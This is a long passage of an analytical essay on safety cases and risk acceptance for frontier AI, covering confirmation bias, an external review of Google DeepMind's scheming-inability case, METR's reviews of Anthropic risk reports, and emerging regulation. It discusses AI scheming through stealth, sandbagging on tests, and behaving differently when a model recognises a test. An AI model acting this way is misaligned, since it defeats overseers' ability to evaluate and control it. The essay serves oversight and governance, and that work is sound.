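The first premise is true of weak arguments. For H1, the network break-in, the company could present 100 harmful requests that the model refused. It could probably have found 100 refusals even if the model were badly protected, so they are almost no evidence that the model is well protected. Companies cannot produce stronger evidence for every system. A developer whose model raises novices to 30 out of 40 on the hacking exercises cannot honestly report a score of 8. The premise is a good reason not to credit a company merely for having a safety case, but it does not mean that all safety cases are equally worthless.

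The second premise describes confirmation bias, which people who work on safety cases take seriously. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) say some objections to safety cases rest on false premises, but they call this one credible. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce an untainted safety case. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Leveson's criticisms echo the main problems that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case.

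Honest staff can produce this bias. Suppose the staff testing for H1 accept a low score on the hacking exercises but check for a scoring error when the score is high. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but over many tests the staff will catch most of the mistakes that make the model look dangerous and few of those that make it look safe.

Leveson's conclusion also assumes that reviewers will miss the flaws that biased authors leave in. Wilkinson, the former North Sea regulator, disputes this. He says that the British and Australian offshore regimes emphasise rigorous challenge by the regulator because of confirmation bias, and that Leveson gives the regulator's role too little attention. He also thinks the quality of the regulator matters, including its status and what it pays its staff. His reply is persuasive for an oil platform but weaker for a frontier AI model, because unless a law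 requires outside testing, the developer can write the safety case, choose who reviews it and make the final decision.

### Trying to show that the system is unsafe

Leveson proposes that people instead try to show that the system is unsafe, so that their tendency to find what they are looking for helps them find hazards.

Leveson describes an assessment of the risk of inadvertent launch in an American missile defence system, carried out by people who were not advocates for the system. They used a method she developed, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts map who or what controls each part of the system, work out which behaviour those controls must prevent, and look for ways it could happen anyway. The team found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios every component was working as intended,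 so an analysis of component failures would have missed them. Leveson is reporting on her own method, but the six-month delay suggests that the programme took the findings seriously.

If such a team finds no way to cause harm, however, concluding that the system is safe still requires an argument, whose strength depends on who looked, for how long and with what access. Leveson's remedy improves the evidence, but a regulator that approves a system still has to infer safety from it.

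Finding flaws in a safety argument can also mislead. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 exchange on the mailing list for safety engineers, points out that some systems with arguments full of holes are acceptably safe in operation. Refuting the company's case for H1 would show that the company has not justified the release, but it would not show that break-ins will follow.

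People who work from prescribed tasks can be biased as well. An engineer who rates H1 "Improbable" may spare the company an expensive redesign, and has the same motive to do this as someone writing a safety case. Wilkinson observes that prescriptive rules in effect imply that compliance will keep people safe, which is just as hard to prove. Another message in the *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* exchange describes companies that present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation certifiers and to safety case regulators. Its writer saw no systematic bias in how assessors worked under either system, but did see bias in a rule in an international standard that lets developers reuse old software as "proven in use", because the rule requires too little documentation.

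Safety cases have two features designed to counter bias. The first is the list of defeaters, which helps, although the author still chooses which doubts to record and when to consider them answered. The second is the counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion. Its author has the task Leveson recommends and can challenge the developer's claims directly. For H1, a counter-case might argue that the hacking exercises are too unlike real networks for a low score to mean much. It would need its own evidence, such as a model that failed the exercises but helped a novice in a more realistic trial.

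### Greenblatt's objection

Leveson worries mainly about certification. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries about how writing a safety case affects the researchers. Greenblatt thinks having to argue that a model is safe would have "bad epistemic effects" on them, making them reason less well. These effects would be worse at an AI company because it would probably not stop if its staff failed to produce a good case, and the staff would then be under pressure to make the company look as good as possible.

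Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports instead. A risk report collects the significant evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk, including evidence that looks bad for the company. It covers incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. It need not state how large the risk is. For H1, the report would include the model's test scores, the successful attempts to get past the filter, and the views of the engineers who built it, so that outsiders could reach their own conclusions.

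Greenblatt also sets out the main argument against this proposal, which is that a developer should have to show that its model is safe, and a risk report may suggest that it can proceed without doing so. Evidence will be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. Under a safety case regime, a lack of evidence means the company cannot justify its release, but people reading a risk report may conclude from the same lack that there is no compelling evidence of danger.

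Greenblatt agrees that the developer should bear the burden of proof, but expects requiring safety cases to produce bad ones, and doubts that exposing a bad one would be enough to stop a company. The disagreement is therefore partly political, because it depends on whether a regulator can block a release. If one can, a failed safety case has consequences, and giving up the burden of proof would be a large loss. If nobody can, an honest collection of evidence may be more useful than a polished argument.

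Working on safety cases may also help researchers notice problems. One researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* became interested in a neglected problem, that different AI models may share the same flaws, only after considering what a comprehensive safety case would need. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic reports that the company's staff had worked on such cases for more than two years, including detailed ones for hypothetical models, but that writing one about a model in use revealed important constraints.

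Anthropic published the document Bowman was describing as a "risk report", but it argues that the risk is low, as a safety case does, so the two formats overlap in practice. Greenblatt would accept a safety case as part of a risk report, provided the report also included criticism of it.

### Arguments about an adversary

Some AI safety researchers have a different reason to doubt that safety cases suit AI. Traditional safety engineers deal mostly with complicated systems made of parts they understand, which fail through heat, wear, mistakes and bad luck. The worst AI risks involve an adversary, either a malicious user or possibly the model itself. An intruder who reads about a filter may change tactics, whereas publishing a safety argument about a battery doesn't change how it overheats.

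For H1, this weakens two kinds of evidence. Past performance is a poor guide if attackers are still learning, and the strongest available evidence may be that capable people tried to break the system and failed. Partly for this reason, one researcher prefers the term "risk cases". Publishing the full argument could also help an intruder choose which control to attack, so the company may have good reason to withhold details that critics need.

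Others reply that the difficulty comes from the technology. If nobody can make a good argument that a model is safe against a determined adversary, that is useful to know before release, and a hazard log would not make the adversary easier to predict. This seems right, but it means a safety case for an AI model may go out of date quickly, and outside reviewers will often have to choose between working with public material alone and accepting a company's conditions for seeing more.

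### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The most detailed test of what outsiders can do with public material is a review from April 2026. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the safety case that Google DeepMind had published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, and its argument has two premises:

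- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth (skill at acting without its overseers noticing) and basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and how people are using it).
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. The developer supported the first premise with published research and an analysis of threats, and the second with tests.

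Six people reviewed the case, each working about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The work had seven steps:

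1. The team studied safety cases and Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield had developed with Rushby.
2. Each member read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would simply adopt a colleague's view.
3. The team checked the purpose, scope and logic of the case. Two members each took one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work.
4. They drew a model of the whole system, because Google DeepMind had not published one. The AI model was only one of its 11 components, which also included tools, memory, monitors and human reviewers.
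5. They worked out their own list of ways the system could cause severe harm, and developed four of them.
6. They weighed the test results and checked whether the cited research supported the claims.
7. They thought of several arguments against the case and developed the three most promising into counter-cases.

#### Problems with the scope

The reviewers found some of the most serious problems before they reached the test results. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it only as research. The main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", literally covers accidents and other harms unrelated to scheming. The developer had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

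The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also objected that the case depended on the model lacking abilities that the developer was working to improve, such as situational awareness, which makes a model more useful. The case extended to immediate successors within four months, but the developer had not said what observation would invalidate it sooner.

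#### An unsupported premise

Google DeepMind's first premise compares models with employees, arguing that if ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. The developer's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting it in the paper.

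They offered two accidents as counterexamples, neither of which required anyone to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and losses exceeded $460 million.

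The examples are less decisive than the reviewers suggest. Knight Capital's losses were less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, so Google DeepMind could answer that its argument concerns deliberate concealment. But it would then have to narrow its main claim to harm through scheming, as the reviewers recommend.

#### Ratings of the evidence

The reviewers rated the evidence on each claim about the tests as strong, moderate or weak confirmation, as mixed or neutral, or as disconfirmation.

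| Claim | Rating |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the ability a model would need for real scheming | Moderate confirmation |
| The model does worse than people on those tests | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak confirmation |
| A model that fails the situational awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak confirmation |
| The model fails those tests | Moderate confirmation |
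| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak confirmation |

"Weak confirmation" means the evidence favours the claim only slightly, not that the claim is false. The reviewers had moderate confidence in the claims about the model's test performance, and much less in the claims about what it could do in actual use. The inability argument for H1 is also weakest in its claims about actual use.

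The reviewers could have expressed these ratings as likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a model fails a test. One reviewer thinks this was 90% likely if the model lacks the ability, and 60% likely even if it has the ability, because the test is poor. The ratio is 1.5, so a reviewer who began with even odds should now be 60% confident that the model lacks the ability. A colleague who puts the second figure at 20% gets a ratio of 4.5 and, from the same starting odds, a confidence of 82%, and neither has data to show whose figure is right.

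Combining tests makes the problem worse if related tests are counted as independent. If 11 independent tests each had a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be about 86, and confidence would rise from 50% to almost 99%. Google DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness, but the reviewers found that nine were variations on one task and counted only about three distinct tests. Three independent tests with a ratio of 1.5 would give a combined ratio of about 3.4 and raise confidence to 77%.

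The reviewers said they did not publish numerical estimates because the inputs were subjective and the evidence overlapped. They added that the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use, which no formula for combining scores can resolve. The two members who did the weighing found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs were not directly useful. Their experience is consistent with the earlier attempts to put probabilities on safety arguments.

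#### The three counter-cases

In each counter-case, the reviewers challenge something the developer's argument depends on. They say they were not trying to show that severe harm will occur.

The first counter-case is that the tests cannot establish that the abilities are absent. It has six parts, any one of which the reviewers consider sufficient if it is strong enough. Among other things, the developer had not ruled out deliberate underperformance by the model, had mainly tested the model without its tools and memory, and had relied almost entirely on one type of evidence. The reviewers also argue that systems able to cause severe harm typically need a demonstrated failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing that through testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule.

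The second counter-case is that the developer relied on human oversight without describing it. The published case did not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. The comparison with employees is also doubtful, because an AI system can work faster than a person and produce more than people can realistically check.

Third, evidence about a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. Test results for one version may not apply after an update, the testing software may contain errors, managers may weaken oversight under commercial pressure, and staff may lack the necessary training. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require assurance about these matters.

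The first two counter-cases identify gaps that Google DeepMind could fill by doing more tests or describing its oversight. The third would succeed against almost any safety case that an AI company has published, so it is less useful for judging this one. The reviewers acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

#### What the review achieved

In an appendix, the reviewers list 20 defeaters and credit Google DeepMind with already noting ten of them. Confirmation bias therefore did not stop the developer's researchers from seeing half the listed problems. They still judged that the case would hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. Requiring authors to record their doubts would not have changed this, but a reviewer with the power to reject the case until they had dealt with those doubts might have.

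The review also has limits. The reviewers judged the document as if it supported a decision to deploy the model, but it may have been only a research exercise. If it was, many of the faults they found matter less. One reviewer had helped invent the method they were testing. Because the developer did not respond point by point, outsiders cannot tell which criticisms it could have answered from unpublished material. The reviewers say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing.

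The paper records no change to the safety case or to Google DeepMind's use of the model. The paper appeared about 11 months after the safety case, by which time a developer may well have moved on to a newer model. The reviewers also worry that public criticism could discourage other companies from publishing theirs, since keeping a safety case private avoids this kind of scrutiny.

### Access inside the companies

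METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had much better access for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assesses Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developer's or users' interests. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critical review by its own stress-testing team, sample test data and interviews with key employees. METR also had Anthropic complete a checklist to confirm assumptions the argument depended on, and asked whether any employee had raised concerns as a whistleblower.

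METR agreed that the risk was low but found faults in the reasoning. For example, Anthropic had taken the model being easy to trick into breaking its rules as a sign that it was unreliable at complex tasks, and METR thought this was barely evidence. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those are new, so Anthropic dealt with more of the original issues than the drop in the totals, though its conclusion did not change.

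METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, again agrees that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but records two major disagreements. The model might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of employees. METR would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which also means the review came too late to inform the decision to release it.

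In private correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of its published experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result and slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR assessed it in a second review and expected the public version to change accordingly.

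METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, on the risk of AI automating research and development. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), people tend to give poorly calibrated answers to surveys like the one Anthropic relied on. The section also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR again expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

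The question of speed came up again with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not done so. METR reviewed the report in November and said it understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. In a separate study that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

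Five days after that study, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests that METR's work may have had some influence, but it does not establish that METR changed Anthropic's mind, because Anthropic based its statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

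Two newer arrangements place outsiders inside a company for longer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had received access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November).

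The table compares who controls each kind of review.

| Review | Scope | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's safety case, April 2026 | The reviewers decided, but had only public material | None needed | The reviewers published; the developer could comment on a draft |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, October 2025 and March 2026 | Anthropic's report set the subject; METR chose its questions | Anthropic decided, and METR commented publicly on the decisions | METR published, but withheld some of Anthropic's private answers |
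| METR's acceleration study, November 2026 | METR made its own estimate from internal data | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | METR published |
| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Access like that of employees | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | OpenAI and each assessor agree it in advance | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can request a delay |

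The redactions became more important over time. Anthropic withheld five passages from the public version of its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR judged that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding, and said that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions. By November the withheld material included most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic withheld this evidence because it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, but withholding the evidence means the public has to trust METR's judgement, much as it previously had to trust Anthropic's.

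A reviewer can reduce this problem by stating what effect the redactions had. METR did so in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Greenblatt had proposed this practice, and had also proposed that outsiders comment on whether each redaction was reasonable.

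Greenblatt also proposed that outsiders write the risk report, with full employee access but no place in the company's management. METR's position inside Anthropic comes close to this. It may help with the complaint that AI developers leave safety arguments until a model is finished, because someone present during training can object before the developer has made the important decisions. The comparison with bank examiners is generous, though, since examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it.

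OpenAI's arrangement gives the company more control over which questions assessors investigate. For example, an assessor whose agreed scope covers a model's behaviour in tests may never learn how managers responded to the results. Using four organisations partly offsets this, because they have different expertise and one may notice what another missed. The ability to request publication delays also matters more in AI than in most industries, since a report that appears two months late may concern a model the company has already replaced.

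None of these arrangements would reliably catch a developer that tried to deceive its reviewers. METR has acknowledged that in 2025 it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not work against a company trying to game the review.

### What an outsider could attack in a hazard log

The reviews so far have all concerned written arguments. An outsider given a hazard log in the form that MIL-STD-882E prescribes would have different, and in some ways better, things to check. For H1, the outsider could ask for the report of the test named in the entry and see whether the two agree. If the log left out a hazard that appeared in other companies' logs, the outsider could easily spot the omission.

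The team that examined Google DeepMind's case had no such record. The developer had described three threats in prose, and the reviewers had to analyse the hazards, model the system and estimate how dangerous a failure would be themselves, which took part of their four person-months. They recommend that developers give reviewers a hazard log that lists causes, consequences and severity ratings, and an argument that the list is complete.

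The military standard does not require that last item, which limits what a critic can do. The reviewers' most useful finding was that Google DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to a claim about test performance but only weak support to a claim about real use. They could show this because the developer had written down both claims and connected them. In a log, the same work would appear as a test in one field and a probability level in another. An outsider might suspect that the level was too low, but would have to guess how the engineers had derived it from the test.

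The public also usually cannot read a defence programme's log, so someone who read about the system in a newspaper would have nothing to examine. A government official who doubts a rating can refuse to accept the risk, which none of the AI reviewers can do.

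## Who accepts the remaining risk under current AI rules

Under US Defense Department policy, the rank of the official who accepts a risk rises with the risk's rating. The programme manager can accept a Low or Medium risk. A Serious risk goes to the executive who oversees a group of programmes, and a High risk goes to the service's top acquisition official. All three work for the government that will use the system, not for the contractor that built it, and any of them can refuse to accept a risk.

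In British practice, the duty holder accepts the risk. For example, the company that runs an oil platform decides whether the platform's remaining risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and it earns money from the platform if it decides that they are. But it cannot operate the platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case, and it has a legal duty to protect the workers, who are the people most at risk.

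For most frontier models, the developer accepts the risk, but most of the harm would fall on third parties. In H1, the network break-in, an executive at the developer approves the release, and the factory that later loses a week's production may never have bought the model. Nobody represents the factory in that decision, whereas on a defence programme a user representative would take part.

Governments have begun to write rules for these decisions. Some rules prescribe a test or safeguard, some require a documented process, and some require the developer to justify its conclusion. The rules also differ in who can overrule the developer.

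### Europe's written justification

The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce that duty from 2 August 2026. A company can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter breaks the duty into steps. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must meet the duty another way.

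A signatory writes one framework for all its models and a separate model report for each. It sends the report to the Commission's AI Office at about the time of release. The report must contain a "detailed justification" for the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For H1, the company would have to explain why the remaining risk of break-ins is acceptable given its filter, its account checks and its red team's results, rather than just list them.

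The company also chooses what "acceptable" means. An early version of METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample based mainly on the Code, shows how much discretion this gives the company. It covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines an unacceptable tier as a level at which the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards, which is circular until the company supplies its own criteria. A company could copy the sample, satisfy much of the Code and still have a dangerous model. In a later edition (2025), METR adds that it does not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

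The AI Office does not approve models in advance. It can demand information, run its own evaluations, require changes, restrict a model or have it withdrawn, and the Commission can fine the company. The developer therefore accepts the risk first, and officials may overrule it later. Late intervention would work reasonably well for H1, because the company hosts the model and could cut off access, but it would not affect copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

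### The published frameworks of California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework that describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards and reviews them before a release. The company must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks when it releases a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

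California, like the voluntary NIST framework, lets each company decide how much risk to tolerate, but a developer there breaks the law if it departs from the process it has published. A developer that sets a lax threshold and keeps to it therefore complies.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends this design as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may fix bad policies in law, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies choose their methods but requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The report says that California still needs a stronger system of independent assessment and better information about serious incidents, and that the law should not be the final step. On this account, SB 53 is mainly a way to learn about the risks, and nobody should take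 compliance as a sign that the risks are acceptable.

SB 53 may not cover H1. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A factory shutdown costing $10 million belongs in the most severe category of the military risk matrix, but that is only one hundredth of SB 53's damage threshold.

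New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a limit on the risk itself that courts could have applied. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois has also followed California with SB 315. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) listed the Illinois measure in June among "recent and pending" state measures.

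New York's retreat fits a wider pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared state bills with rules abroad and found that the most demanding bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Legislatures have mostly codified what leading companies already did, including accepting the remaining risk themselves.

### A classified test in Washington

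President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of early June 2026, relies on a prescribed test. National security officials build a classified benchmark of advanced hacking ability, and a model that reaches its threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to the model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

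For H1, the scheme has one clear advantage over the state laws, because the developer does not choose the threshold. Keeping the exercises secret also helps, since a developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold. But the scheme is voluntary, and a high score leads only to access. After the 30 days, the developer still decides whether to release the model. The score also doesn't account for how good the model's filter is or who can use the model.

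Another problem, according to Mingyan Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers and already have staff who can handle classified information. Government agencies would keep the final decision. This would improve the measurement, but officials would still be deciding which label a model gets rather than whether the public should bear the risk.

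The administration has kept other parts of its approach private or voluntary. In August it finalised a framework for testing frontier models, but *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the administration would not release the text, and CBS News (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. On 29 September, Trump announced an accord in which companies promised internal controls, independent audits and supervision by their boards. The economist Dan Steinbock (2026), a hostile critic, objects in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that nobody can enforce the accord, and Trump's own description of it as "morally binding" implies the same.

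### Proposals before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none is law yet. A Senate draft from September 2026 would give developers a duty of care to the public. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reported that the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would also let the government block a model and would override state AI laws. For H1, the developer would have to defend its filter to an official who could block the model, much as an oil company defends its platform.

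The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would require each "very large" developer to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the federal government. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), verifiers would have access to unredacted material, and penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day. *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines an assessment as a review of whether the developer's safeguards and governance are adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". To apply that phrase, a verifier would need some view of what level is acceptable. Because developers would hire their own verifiers, they may also prefer lenient ones, as companies sometimes do with financial auditors. The verifiers' rigour would therefore depend heavily on how readily the government revoked licences.

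*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, takes the task-based approach furthest. Under its plan, "the government defines the hazard, independent examiners verify the safeguards". The proposal names no sponsor and is separate from the principles that Senator Maria Cantwell published in October, which also give the federal government a part in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

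NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies while models were under development, with full access to facilities and models. Military and intelligence uses would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before deployment. A contractor that knowingly hid a serious risk could be liable for the harm.

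The hazard levels would work much like the software criticality index in MIL-STD-882E, in which a rating determines the minimum work required. They would give all AI developers a common scale for the first time. The proposal bases this scale on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels, which are easier to assign. An inspector can work out a nuclear facility's category largely from the quantity of radioactive material on site, and a biologist usually knows which organism is in the laboratory. An examiner would have to test an AI model to find its level, and a poor test could assign a dangerous model too low a level.

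The proposal also omits the last step of the military process, in which a defence official can refuse to accept the risk of a weapon that has passed all its tests. Under the proposal, an examiner checks that the safeguards match the level, but it does not specify who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or whether anyone can stop a release once the developer has installed every required safeguard.

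Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

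Amodei had earlier asked for less. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, on a 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, reported that he was urging Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish their plans for reducing risk. The new outline is the only one of these proposals aimed mainly at decisions before release. The waiting period is also practical because regulators can enforce it without estimating a probability. Its length is a guess, though, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Sacks has a point, since a large company can absorb compliance costs more easily than its smaller rivals. But a power to block training would also bind Anthropic, and would hurt it more than most companies.

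The table applies each scheme to H1. "Developer" means that the company releasing the model makes the decision.

| Scheme | Main demand | What the company would provide for H1 | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Justification | A report explaining why the risk is acceptable | Developer; the AI Office can intervene afterwards |
| SB 53 and similar state laws | Documented process | A published framework and a risk summary, if the possible harm is large enough | Developer |
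| Executive Order 14409 | Prescribed test | Up to 30 days' access to the model | Developer |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Justification | Proof of reasonable steps, on request | Developer, unless the government blocks the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Documented process with an outside assessment | Unredacted access for a licensed verifier | Developer, subject to the verifier's findings |
| November hazard levels | Prescribed safeguards | Whatever safeguards the model's level requires | Not specified |
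| Amodei's outline | Documented process and outside tests | A risk assessment and test results | Developer, unless the government blocks training |

### How the companies decide

Most of these schemes leave the decision with the developer, so its own frontier safety framework matters a great deal. METR counted 12 companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the policies of five of these companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with international risk management standards.

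The standards make top management accountable for managing risk and give a separate body the job of overseeing it. The companies arranged this in different ways. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided whether certain measures were sufficient, and shared their plans with the board and a trust. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group handled risks and a board committee had an oversight role. Microsoft assigned the job to executive officers, and Google assigned it to a council. All of these people belong to the company or its governing bodies. This is also normal under the standards, which set out how an organisation should manage its risks and do not refer the decision to a government.

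Ziosi and colleagues found a larger gap in the thresholds. Airliner designers must keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. The AI thresholds mostly described dangerous abilities, and companies gave little explanation of why they had drawn the lines there or how likely and severe the harm would be on either side. Readers could not tell whether one company's top tier for hacking was as dangerous as its top tier for biology, or as another company's top tiers. Anthropic explained its choice better than most, saying it had loosely modelled its levels on the biosafety system. The November proposal would borrow from the same system, so government levels could have the same fault unless the agencies explained why they drew each line where they did.

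Some companies also measured only the risk that their own model would add, which OpenAI called marginal risk. For H1, suppose a rival's model already leads to ten break-ins a year, and a new model would raise the total to eleven. The new model's developer can truthfully say that its release adds only one. If ten more developers reason the same way and each adds one, the total reaches 21, though nobody has decided whether 21 break-ins a year is acceptable. A defence official who accepts the risk of a single weapon faces a similar difficulty, but the department can consider the combined risk of its programmes, while no AI company has authority over its competitors' releases.

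In the comparison, company frameworks had useful features that the general standards lacked, such as early test results that trigger a fuller evaluation, and tests that give a model the tools its users are likely to give it. ISO, the international standards body, reviews its documents about every five years, and committees wrote most of the relevant ones before general-purpose models became common. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards with company frameworks, and ask companies to state how they assess residual risk and whether they weigh it against benefits.

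*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) measured the shortfall by scoring 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%. The score measures how closely a document resembles good practice in those fields, so a careful company with a short document would do badly. The criteria also follow earlier work by Simeon Campos, who helped write the Oxford comparison, so the two studies are not fully independent. Even so, a company with a reason for each of its thresholds could easily have written it down.

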